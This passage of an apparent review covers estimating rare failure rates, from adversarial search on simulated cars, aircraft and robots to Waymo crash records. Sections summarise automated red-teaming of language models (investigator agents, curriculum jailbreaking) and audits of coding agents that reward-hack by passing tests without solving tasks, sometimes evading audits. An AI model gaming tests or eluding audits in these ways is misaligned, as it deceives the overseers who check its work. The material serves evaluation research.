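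Comparing systems by their most likely failure can also mislead. A second aircraft crashes only if the first four gusts are all strong, which happens in 1 in 10,000 landings. Its most likely crash is nine times as probable as the first aircraft's, but it crashes about 430 times less often overall. Lipkis and Agogino warn that readers can easily mistake the tiny probability of a single failure for evidence that a system is exceptionally safe. Running the search longer doesn't help, because the best solutions end up as small variations on one failure.

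Lipkis and Agogino centre an importance-sampling proposal on the failure that the search found. At every step, the simulator draws either an ordinary disturbance or one shifted towards the failure, and weights correct for the change. If the search has found several different failures, the simulator picks one at the start of each rollout and keeps to it, because mixing them at each step could, for example, cancel a gust from the left with one from the right. The estimate still tends to be too low if the search has missed other ways of failing, so they suggest adding an upper bound from plain sampling.

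### The propensity bound

It is hard to train an adversary by reinforcement learning to find prompts that make a language model misbehave when almost every attempt scores zero. A prompt with a 1 in a million chance of success will usually get the same score as one with a 1 in a billion chance. Chowdhury, Schwettmann and Steinhardt (2025) introduced the *propensity bound*, which rewards progress before the first success. Chowdhury (2025) calls it a variational lower bound on the probability of the behaviour.

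The bound follows from the importance-sampling formula. For a prompt x, let q be a proposal that produces only replies showing the behaviour. The probability that the target model shows it is then

p(x) = average over y from q of [ π(y) / q(y) ]

The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

ln p(x) ≥ average over y from q of [ ln π(y) − ln q(y) ]

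The right-hand side equals −KL(q ‖ π), and the two sides are equal only when q is the ideal proposal q*. If a judge scores the behaviour between 0 and 1, adding the logarithm of the score inside the average makes the bound apply to the average score.

If the proposal leaves out a route to the exploit, the lower bound is loose but still true. In the two-route example, where p is 1 in 10,000, a proposal that produces only edits to test.py gives a bound of 1 in 100,000, while one that takes both routes equally often gives 6 in 100,000. With the first proposal, importance sampling would give the same low figure, but as an estimate of p rather than a lower bound. Long replies also loosen the bound. The slight preference between synonyms described earlier would make it too low by a factor of 3.5 after 1,000 tokens and about 270,000 after 10,000.

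The adversary, called an *investigator*, is a language model that writes prompts. Each prompt is answered by a copy of the target altered to show the behaviour readily. The reward combines the judge's score for the answer with the difference between the log-probabilities that the original target and the altered copy assign to it. If a new prompt raises the bound on the probability of the behaviour from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million, the reward rises by 6.9, even though neither prompt would succeed in any practical number of attempts. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) trained earlier investigators on examples and on preferences between prompts. They succeeded on every request in a subset of standard harmful requests and got the target to invent facts 85% of the time.

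Transluce, the lab that developed the bound, reports on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page that investigators trained with the bound found previously unknown behaviours in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, including encouragement of self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts. These results concern p(x) for prompts the investigator wrote. The bound does not measure how often users write similar prompts, and it cannot show that a behaviour is rare.

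Later experiments show how much the power of the search can vary. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, chose harmful behaviours that had never appeared in thousands of attempts on the original targets. When they trained a separate investigator for each behaviour using the propensity bound, the success rate was about zero in 11 of 12 settings. Their own method, which trains the investigator against a weakened target and gradually restores its defences, found successes in all 12, with average success rates of up to 61%. In many of the failed runs, the investigator was still refusing to write attack prompts at the end of training, so the lack of successes in those runs was not evidence about the target.

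The ranking reversed when Burzyński and colleagues trained each investigator on eight behaviours at once. On 39 new behaviours, the propensity bound averaged 60% and 63% on the two targets, while their method averaged 44% and 54%.

### Automated audits of whole rollouts

Newer auditing agents examine whole conversations or agent rollouts. Some try to provoke a behaviour and others read finished rollouts, so their hit rates measure different things.

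*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) extends an auditor that starts from a short description of a behaviour. The auditor generates 100 scenarios, plays the user for three turns in each and scores the behaviour from 0 to 10. When it tested whether a small Qwen model would encourage self-harm, the average score was 23.5% of the maximum with one conversation per scenario and 51% when the auditor kept the best of several. The score reached 100% when the auditor also revised its strategy between rounds and steered the model's replies towards the behaviour. The target model did not change, so the increase came only from the search. The steered replies were no less probable per token than ordinary ones, but as with the most likely crash, this does not give the total probability of the behaviour.

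For coding tasks, an adversary can search for programs that pass the tests without solving the problem. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used a language model to do this and compared each program with a known correct fix. Without that comparison, 14 tasks (28.6%) would have counted as exploitable, but three of them accepted only the correct fix. An honest agent could have an exploit rate of zero even if every task were exploitable. In a separate check of 873 rollouts used to train a coding model, 19.4% passed their tests with a program that behaved differently from the correct fix on a case the task described. That figure includes honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating.

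*SWE-Marathon* (2026) reports an audit of 1,300 rollouts on very long software tasks. About 13.8% of the rollouts contained an attempted exploit and 10.2% submitted one, but none of these earned a reward. By the rule of three, the rate of rewarded exploits would be below 0.23% if the rollouts were independent and the audit missed nothing. However, the audit detects only exploits that leave traces or trigger an alarm, and an exploit subtle enough to pass the task's checks might escape the audit too. *SWE-Marathon* therefore treats its rates as lower bounds.

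The audit in *OWE-Bench* (2026) is stricter about what it counts. Language models read every rollout, people check each finding, and an attempt counts only if the agent's commands show its purpose. The audit excluded eleven borderline cases. Hand-checking removes false alarms but cannot recover exploits that the models missed. Reading only the start or end of a rollout would miss many exploits, since *BenchShield* (2026) found that they mostly emerged partway through. It found exploits in 314 of 456 rollouts (69%), but that rate applies to the collection it examined, not to agents in ordinary use.

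Researchers can measure an auditor's miss rate on known exploits. Huang and colleagues gave reviewers only the submitted work from 505 confirmed reward hacks, and the reviewers cleared 33 of them, or 6.5% (95% interval 4.7% to 9.0%). Correcting a count of exploits for this miss rate would raise the count by about 7%. The correction covers only exploits like the confirmed ones, which other reviewers had already recognised.

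## Failure estimates for simulated vehicles, aircraft and robots

Engineers used importance sampling, splitting and adversarial search on simulated vehicles and aircraft several years before researchers tried these methods on language models. A simulator can run the same car or rocket millions of times, so many of these studies also counted failures by plain sampling and compared their estimates with the count.

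Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, divide the field into three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Studies of the third task mostly share one set-up. The evaluator leaves the policy unaltered and draws a set of disturbances x, such as gusts of wind or the behaviour of other drivers, from a distribution P(x) that describes ordinary conditions. The simulator runs once and returns a safety measure f(x), such as the shortest distance to another vehicle. The run counts as a failure if f(x) is at or below a threshold γ, so the failure rate is

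p = probability that f(x) ≤ γ, when x comes from P

The safety measure also serves as a progress score, because a run with a low f(x) came close to failing.

### Importance sampling on a highway

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated six cars on a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. The policy under test drove one car, using laser range sensors. Neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic drove the other five. The disturbances were about 500 numbers: the cars' starting positions, directions and speeds, and 404 weights from the network that imitated human drivers. The safety measure was the shortest *time to collision* during the run. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to meet if both kept moving as they were.

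The cross-entropy method produced a proposal in which other cars boxed in the test car and those behind it drove 20% faster. O'Kelly and colleagues limited how far the proposal could change the other drivers' behavior, to keep their driving realistic and the importance weights stable. The table gives dangerous events per million simulations, with standard errors.

| Time to collision below | Plain sampling, 1.3 million runs | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs | Plain sampling, 100,000 runs |
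|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 seconds | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 9 | 20 ± 14 |
| 0.15 seconds | 81 ± 8 | 66 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 |
| 0.19 seconds | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 seconds | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

Importance sampling was more precise than plain sampling for the rarest events and no better for the most common ones. At 0.19 seconds, its estimate was 19% below the reference, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. This could be chance, or the proposal may have sampled some kinds of dangerous driving too rarely.

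O'Kelly and colleagues report that importance sampling reduced the variance by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on the threshold. But that comparison excludes the 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations used to learn the proposal distribution. If they had used all 600,000 simulations for plain sampling, the standard error for the rarest events would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of importance sampling.

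They then reused the same settings on a second policy, which drove from camera images and took about 15 times as long to simulate. This time they allowed only 20,000 simulations for learning the proposal and used another 50,000 for the estimate. They estimated the rate of the rarest events at 59 ± 18 per million. Plain sampling with all 70,000 simulations would have had a standard error of about 29 per million, so importance sampling reduced the variance by a factor of about 2.5, even counting the simulations used for learning.

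### Splitting on a driver-assistance system

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) tested OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system that had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads. They again simulated six cars on a highway, this time for up to ten seconds per run, and also varied the weather. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, so failures included some very near misses.

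In about 160,000 plain simulations, the failure rate was roughly 1 in 10,000, or one failure per 1,250 miles at the speeds simulated. This estimate is based on about 16 failures, so its standard error is around 25%. Adaptive splitting, starting from 450 samples, had as little as a tenth of the variance of plain sampling with the same number of simulations. For events more common than 1 in 1,000, plain sampling was more efficient.

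Norden and colleagues improved on this by training a generative model on the failures that splitting had found, then using it as a proposal for importance sampling. The variance of the resulting estimate was about 100 times lower than with plain sampling, even when plain sampling was given all the extra simulations that splitting had used. This combination avoids guessing where the failures are, but the generative model learns only from the kinds of failure that splitting has already found. They acknowledge that the number of samples and how well the Markov chain mixes limit which kinds splitting can find.

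The failures they did find fell into four groups, according to whether there was direct sun or heavy rain and whether the speed difference between the cars was low or high. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the vision system correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software handled that uncertainty poorly and accelerated into the car. Testing either component alone would have missed this failure.

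### Replacing levels with a gradual penalty

Splitting discards every sample below the current level. *Neural bridge sampling*, which Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, instead penalises samples according to how far they are from failure. At stage k, it draws samples in proportion to

P(x) · exp( −β_k · max(0, f(x) − γ) )

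The strength β starts at zero, which gives ordinary conditions, and rises until a fixed share of the samples are failures. Between stages, the algorithm copies the more dangerous samples, then updates them with a Markov chain that uses the slope of f to move towards failure. It estimates the ratio by which the total probability shrinks from each stage to the next and multiplies these ratios, much as splitting multiplies the fractions that pass each level. A neural network reshapes the samples so that neighbouring stages overlap more, which makes the ratios easier to estimate.

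Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulations and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the root-mean-square relative error. The last column, calculated from the published errors, shows how many times more simulations plain sampling would need to match neural bridge sampling.

| System and failure | True probability | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling | Gain over plain sampling |
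|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing out of a valley, low reward | 1 in 63,000 | 49% | 74% | 31% | 2.6 |
| First rocket, misses its landing pad | 1 in 43,000 | 105% | 18% | 10% | 110 |
| Second rocket, misses its landing pad | 1 in 4,200 | 29% | 12% | 9% | 11 |
| First racing policy, low reward | About 1 in 40,000 | 104% | 101% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Second racing policy, low reward | About 1 in 105,000 | 98% | 90% | 35% | 7.8 |

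The reference rates for the first three systems come from 50 million plain simulations each. Racing has only 2 million per policy because each simulation took up to a minute. Its reference rates are therefore rough, and its errors in the table leave out any consistent bias.

The car in the first row had a neural network controller that another team had formally proved would succeed from any starting position in a given range if the car began at rest. Adding a tiny random starting speed made it fail once in 63,000 runs. The failures occupy a thin, irregular region of starting conditions, which is hard for a Markov chain to explore, and splitting did worse than plain sampling. Some of that difference is probably luck, because plain sampling had an error of 49% when it should have had about 79% at this failure rate, even with the full 100,000 simulations.

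The two racing policies had almost identical average rewards (903 and 899), but the first failed more than twice as often, so an average score can be a poor guide to rare failures. Plain sampling with the standard budget couldn't distinguish the two policies at the lowest rewards.

These methods seem to be more efficient than plain sampling only when failures are rarer than about 1 in 1,000. That was the threshold for splitting on OpenPilot and for neural bridge sampling on an artificial test problem, and importance sampling on the highway no longer had an advantage at 1 in 540. The threshold for the three-word events of Yang and colleagues was at least ten times lower, because training a language model as a proposal takes much more compute.

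### Proposals that choose every disturbance

The highway proposal set all the disturbances before the run began, but a proposal can also choose each one during the run, in response to what the system has just done. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, trained proposals of this kind on a controller that keeps a pendulum upright. A random push disturbs the pendulum at each of 20 steps, and it falls, either left or right, in about 1 in 51,000 runs.

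The importance weight of a run is a product of 20 factors, one per push. Training resembles the cross-entropy method. Corso and colleagues also trained several proposals at once, assigning each run to the proposal most likely to have produced it. With M proposals, the weight becomes

w(x) = P(x) / [ (q₁(x) + … + q_M(x)) / M ]

so a run that is unlikely under one proposal doesn't get a huge weight if another proposal covers it. Each method had 50,000 runs and ten repeats.

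| Method | Average size of the relative error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 103% | +43% |
| Cross-entropy method, pushes ignore the pendulum's state | 52% | −52% |
| One learned proposal | 51% | −51% |
| Two learned proposals | 10% | −4% |
| Four learned proposals | 14% | +2% |

The single learned proposal usually found falls in only one direction, so its estimates were about half the true rate. The ten estimates had a standard deviation of only two percentage points, so repeating the evaluation would have made the wrong answer look more certain. Plain sampling would need roughly 60 times as many runs to match the accuracy of using two proposals, one specialised in falls to the left and the other in falls to the right. The reference rate is uncertain by about 10%, since it comes from around 98 falls in 5 million runs.

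A single proposal did better in a version where the pushes could take only a few fixed sizes. Its estimates were off by 22% on average, with no sign of underestimation.

*Accelerated policy evaluation*, the method in Xu, Huang and colleagues' *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021), tries to build the ideal proposal directly. It learns v(s), the probability of failure from state s, and chooses each disturbance a with probability

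q(a | s) ∝ P(a | s) · v(next state)

where v is 1 for a crash. For text, v is impractical to calculate, but in a small driving simulation the algorithm can learn an approximation by updating each state's value from the value of the state that comes next.

In the hardest test, a car turned left across the path of one other car and crashed in 1.7 of every million turns. The method settled on an estimate after about 1,000 turns, by which time 75% of the turns drawn from its proposal ended in a crash. Xu and colleagues compare this with 1.76 million turns for plain sampling, which is only enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. Their estimates were imprecise, averaging 2.8 per million over five repeats with a standard deviation of 2.9. Plain sampling would reach that standard deviation with about 200,000 turns, so the method needed about 200 times fewer. It also needed an initial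 proposal that made the other car's behaviour more variable than usual.

The cross-entropy method produced even more crashes on this task but estimated a rate of almost exactly zero. Xu and colleagues suspect that its proposal concentrated on a few kinds of crash. The method made the same mistake on an easier version in which 6% of turns ended in a crash, although 50 plain runs would usually have included at least one crash. The published comparison uses absolute error, which favours underestimates. On the harder version, an estimate of zero has an error of 1.7 per million, lower than the 3.1 per million for accelerated policy evaluation.

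### Stress tests of aircraft software

Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Much of the simulator's internal state was hidden, so the adversary controlled the simulator by choosing the seed of its random number generator at every step.

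Plain sampling had already provided the failure rates. In about 75 million simulated encounters, near-collisions occurred in 3.6 of every 10,000 with ACAS X and 4.4 with its predecessor, TCAS. If every encounter counts equally, that is about 27,000 near-collisions for ACAS X, which puts the relative standard error below 1%. The stress tests looked for the circumstances in which near-collisions could still occur.

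The adversary ran 2,000 iterations on each of 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near-collision in 18 of the encounters. With a later prototype, near-collisions occurred in 1 in 5,700 encounters, based on about 6 million encounters from the same statistical model of air traffic. The adversary's success rate was about 1,000 times higher. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the other 82 encounters had no reachable near-collision or the search had missed one.

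Many of the near-collisions required unlikely flying, such as a pilot turning sharply while descending fast. Others occurred when two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond. The search also found a fault in encounters between three aircraft. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, so all three could receive conflicting messages and end up following the same climb rate, which left them no further apart. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

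Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side in 2,700 encounters. They found 28 near-collisions specific to ACAS X, from 10 encounters, and 39 specific to TCAS, from 22 encounters. This ordering agrees with the plain counts, but many of the near-collisions are probably variations on one another, because the search returned up to ten per encounter.

Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, applied the same approach to software that calculates an aircraft's path from its flight plan. The adversary chose waypoints and winds to find inconsistencies in the length of the predicted path. The software needs a complete flight plan, so the adversary assembled all the waypoints before running it once. It found more failures, and more probable ones, than plain sampling and the cross-entropy method. Moss and colleagues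 were looking for faults to repair and did not estimate a failure rate.

### A commercial truck that plain sampling could not crash

Most driving studies used simple research policies. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. A car cut in front of the truck while random noise distorted the truck's estimate of the car's position. In 2,000 plain simulations the truck never collided, whereas a standard model of a human driver collided in 40%.

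After 1,000 training runs, an adversary trained by adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 simulations. The second method, *diffusion-based failure sampling*, works more like splitting. It repeatedly keeps the 30% of noise sequences that bring the truck closest to the car, retrains a generative model on them, and draws new sequences from it. This method caused only nine collisions in 300 simulations, but the noise that led to them was, on average, about 600 orders of magnitude more probable than the noise behind the stress test's collisions. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the car, and the other five were failures of the planner.

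Neither percentage is a failure rate, because Warner and colleagues did not weight the collisions back to P(x). The only bound on the collision rate in this scenario still comes from the plain simulations, which put it below 1 in 670 by the rule of three. For P(x), they set the noise at the largest level a safety specification would allow rather than measuring it on real sensors, so a sensor that meets the specification should do at least as well.

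### Why language agents are harder

In these simulations, the evaluator can write a formula for the distribution of disturbances. Importance weights therefore depend on a limited set of numbers, such as 24 for a racing track, 100 for the winds around a rocket and about 500 for the highway, and the evaluator can treat the policy as a black box. A coding agent adds its own randomness at every token, so calculating the weights requires its probabilities for thousands of tokens. There is also no formula for the probability that a user will submit a particular programming job.

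Physical failures also have a natural progress score. Two vehicles have to get close before they collide, and a simulator can measure the distance between them at every moment. *SCARCE* (2026) describes the need for an expert to design such a score as the bottleneck of classical splitting, and says language models make this problem especially clear. It instead learns a representation of the samples and scores each one by its closeness to the region of failures. For a reward exploit that nobody has seen, it is unclear what data would show where that region is.

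Expert knowledge also helps evaluators design proposals. Yang and colleagues note that evaluators in finance and manufacturing often build them from mathematical analysis or the known structure of the problem. Lipkis and Agogino warn that relying on such knowledge can bias a test towards what the expert expects and make it less independent.

Vehicle simulations are also cheap to run. The truck simulations cost about 1.6 cents each in computing, at least 300 times less than the $5 to $50 that Thaman estimates for an agent rollout. Each rocket's reference rate came from 50 million runs, which would cost at least $250 million with a coding agent. Making a simulation repeat reliably can take some engineering, though. The parts of OpenPilot normally exchange messages in no fixed order, so Norden and colleagues had to force them to run in sequence.

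Research on physical systems offers no such help with long sequences or multiple ways to fail. The pendulum runs lasted only 20 steps, and Corso and colleagues report that their methods failed in early experiments that required choosing many disturbances at each step. Engineers interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests self-driving systems, said they already use techniques similar to splitting, and named scenarios with many variables as a key limitation. Warner and colleagues found that the truck's adversary tended to settle on one pattern of failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes narrow coverage as a common weakness of methods that search for individual failures.

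Two proposals were enough for the pendulum because it can fall in only two directions, and this is known before the test begins. An evaluator has no complete list of the ways a coding agent could get an undeserved reward, so they would not know how many proposals to train or whether one was missing.

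## Simulated failure rates against operating records

The simulation studies mostly checked their estimates against more runs of the same simulator. Checking an estimate against real roads requires a failure rate published before the system enters service, and enough miles afterward to count the failures. Self-driving cars have now driven enough miles for most kinds of crash.

### The miles needed to count deaths

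By 2015, Google's 55 self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, with 11 crashes and no deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles it would take to judge a fleet's safety from test driving alone.

Their benchmark was the US death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate falls to this level when

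n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need 12.5 years to drive about 275 million miles. Even a fleet with half the death rate of human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death.

Estimating the fatality rate takes much longer. A 95% interval that extends 20% either side of the estimate requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, the hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years.

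The third calculation is for a fleet that really is safer than human drivers. If H is the human rate and λ the fleet's, the distance needed to show the difference is

n = λ × [ (1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ) ]²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a fleet with 20% fewer deaths, n is about 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculations for more common events:

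| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

"Driving to Safety" concluded that developers of self-driving cars could not demonstrate a low death rate by test-driving before release. The death rate for human drivers also changes while the test is running. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

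### A real car in simulated traffic

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, tried to reduce the test miles needed by making the surrounding traffic more dangerous. They used importance sampling over the actions of other drivers. Every tenth of a second, the simulator selects one of 33 actions for each surrounding car: a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations. Nearly all the time, it selects them to match how drivers behaved in recorded traffic. When a crash is possible within about a second, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening car makes a hostile move, such as cutting in.

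The importance weight is a product over all the steps of a drive, but only these critical moments change it, which helps keep the weights stable on long drives. The network also learns only from the critical moments, which removed 99.8% of the steps from the training data on 400-metre highway drives. When the network learned from drives produced by its current version, the crash estimates were too low, so Feng and colleagues collected the training data with a fixed policy instead.

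The table gives the number of tests needed for an interval that extends 30% either side of the estimated crash rate.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Hostile traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, 400 metres of two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated car, 25 km of highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated car, roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
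| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

Feng and colleagues checked the first row by simulating 234 million drives in ordinary traffic. The crash rate was 1.58 in 10 million, which implies about 37 crashes and a standard error of around 16%. The weighted estimate from hostile traffic agreed with this rate, both overall and for separate types of crash, which is good evidence that the weights were correct. But the ordinary traffic was also a simulation, built from recorded driving, so the comparison could not reveal an error in the simulator.

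The evidence for the last two rows is weaker. The real car was a Lincoln running open-source driving software, and the other cars existed only in a traffic simulator. Nobody could drive 25 million tests on a track, so that figure presumably comes from the estimated crash rate. At this precision, plain sampling needs about 30 crashes, or 30/p tests if the crash rate is p, so an estimate of p that was ten times too low would make the claimed saving ten times too large.

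The tests varied only the surrounding vehicles and the shape of the road, and did not include bad weather. Because the other cars were virtual, the tests also could not measure how often the car's sensors would miss a real one.

### The record of driverless cars

Google's project became Waymo, which now runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, nearly the distance in the first RAND calculation. The company publishes its crash rates alongside a human benchmark. The counts and intervals below are calculated from its published figures, treating the human rate as exact.

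| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The benchmark covers all human drivers in the same areas, including drunk and distracted ones, but excludes freeways. Waymo weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most and assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. The serious-injury count leaves out any crash for which the company does not yet have the police report. The count includes only three crashes, so one missing report would matter.

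In *Rise of the machines*, an independent comparison published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the operators' crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted 64 Waymo crashes that met this standard over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The rate was 0.32 times that of human drivers, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For nonfatal injury crashes, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32), based on 14 crashes. Including another seven crashes with injuries of unknown severity would raise the ratio only to about 0.28. Part of the reduction is because nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside to be hurt.

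The choice of benchmark can matter more than the statistical error. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported injuries explains a factor of about 1.5. The remaining factor of 3.6 must come from the choice of streets and other differences in method. The two analyses also count Waymo's own injury crashes differently. They find reductions of 90% and 76% in San Francisco, and no published interval includes the uncertainty from these choices of benchmark and method.

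Insurance claims data don't depend on which crashes people report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. All three sources show fewer injuries, so the reduction is hard to attribute to the benchmark alone.

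### Outcomes still too rare to judge

More serious crashes took longer to assess. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) describes its analysis of 56.7 million miles as the first to reach statistical conclusions about airbag deployments and serious injuries in a driverless fleet.

It remains uncertain whether Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, but at the human rate in the same cities, only about 1.1 would be expected over that distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would therefore have had a 33% chance of having no fatal crashes.

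At that human rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected over 271.3 million miles, twice as many as at the RAND benchmark rate. The difference arises partly because Teoh and colleagues count every vehicle involved in a fatal crash and include only city streets. Waymo's main table combines deaths with serious injuries. Its fatal crash rate would be significantly below the human rate only if at most one of the three crashes in the table was fatal.

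Estimates for smaller groups of crashes are also uncertain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for the Atlanta area, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so a fleet with the human rate would have none about 15% of the time. For crashes involving cyclists, Teoh and colleagues found a ratio of 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, based on three crashes, which are too few to tell whether Waymo was better or worse. Waymo's longer record shows nine crashes with injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65.

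### Failures on the road

A failure on the road can have at least three explanations. The tests may have omitted the scenario, the simulator may have reproduced it incorrectly, or the evaluators may have covered it but underestimated its rate. Teoh and colleagues mention three cases that led to official investigations, and in each, the crash alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

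**Cruise.** Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which dragged them and probably made the injuries worse. Cruise's simulations may have lacked this scenario. The tests by Feng and colleagues include no pedestrians, so they would have given this sequence a probability of zero. Their drives also end at the first contact, so a car that stopped afterwards would get the same result as one that kept moving. More simulated miles would not fix either omission, though Cruise's tests may not have had the same gaps.

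In 2018, an Uber development car struck and killed a pedestrian during road testing, before any commercial service. Tests of city driving usually include pedestrians, but they can omit a particular way of crossing the road. The death is also weak evidence of whether Uber had underestimated the failure rate, because the 95% interval from a single event spans a factor of 220.

In 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Through June 2026, Waymo had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers. One crash more or fewer would hardly change the overall rate. But an average over all streets and hours could hide a much higher rate near schools at the start of the day. Waymo cannot adjust its benchmark for the time of day because the traffic data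 are annual averages.

### Forecasts without outcomes

None of the simulated failure rates for cars, rockets or aircraft described above can be matched with a rate later observed in service. The large fall in injuries shows that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver where they operate, but not that anyone estimated their failure rate correctly in advance.

OpenPilot, the driver-assistance system that Norden and colleagues tested, comes closest to allowing this comparison. At their simulated rate of one failure per 1,250 miles, it would have failed about 8,000 times in the 10 million miles it had driven on public roads. But a crash record would not measure the same thing as the simulated rate, because the simulated failures included near misses and, on the road, a human driver was there to take over.

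Waymo describes its road record as validation of the safety case it makes before each software release, but the published comparison is with human drivers rather than with a crash rate the company had forecast. The 271.3 million miles also combine many releases, while a forecast would normally apply to one. The record could test a forecast of serious crashes only loosely, because three crashes in that distance are compatible with any rate from 0.2 to 3.2 per 100 million miles. Most other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

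Indirect measures can be badly wrong. Feng and colleagues cited about 20 disengagements (a human taking over from the software) per million miles for the best self-driving cars in California in 2021, compared with 1.9 crashes per million miles for human drivers. They acknowledged criticism of the measure but still concluded that self-driving cars were well behind people. Teoh and colleagues later counted 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars, so a crash forecast based on the disengagement rate would have been about 16 times too high.

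A plain count of crashes from early service predicted later results much better. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. After 271.3 million miles, the figure is 82%, although the cities and the benchmark have changed. This supports extrapolating from events common enough to count, but it does not test forecasts of an event that nobody had yet seen.

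The missing comparison would be much quicker to make for a widely used coding agent. The agent in the earlier example, used a million times a day, would produce about 100 exploits in ten days, enough to check a forecast. The developer would have to leave the policy unchanged, forecast the exploit rate on the tasks users actually submit, and pay for a judge accurate enough to find the exploits among ten million rollouts.

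## Checking an estimate when the truth is too rare to count

Measuring an exploit rate to within 10% takes about 100 exploits. A policy used a million times a day would produce that many in ten days if the rate were 1 in 100,000. For a rate of 1 in a billion, Yang and colleagues calculate that about 100 billion rollouts are needed, which would take the same policy more than 270 years. Researchers who could run that many rollouts could measure the rate directly and would not need an estimator. For this reason, researchers check their estimators on events whose probability they can find out in some other way.

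### Adding up next-token probabilities

Yang and colleagues tested Iterative Unalignment mainly on the event that a particular word v appears somewhere in an output of L tokens. A word can appear for the first time at only one position, so

I(y) = Σ over positions t [ token t is v ] × [ v has not appeared before t ]
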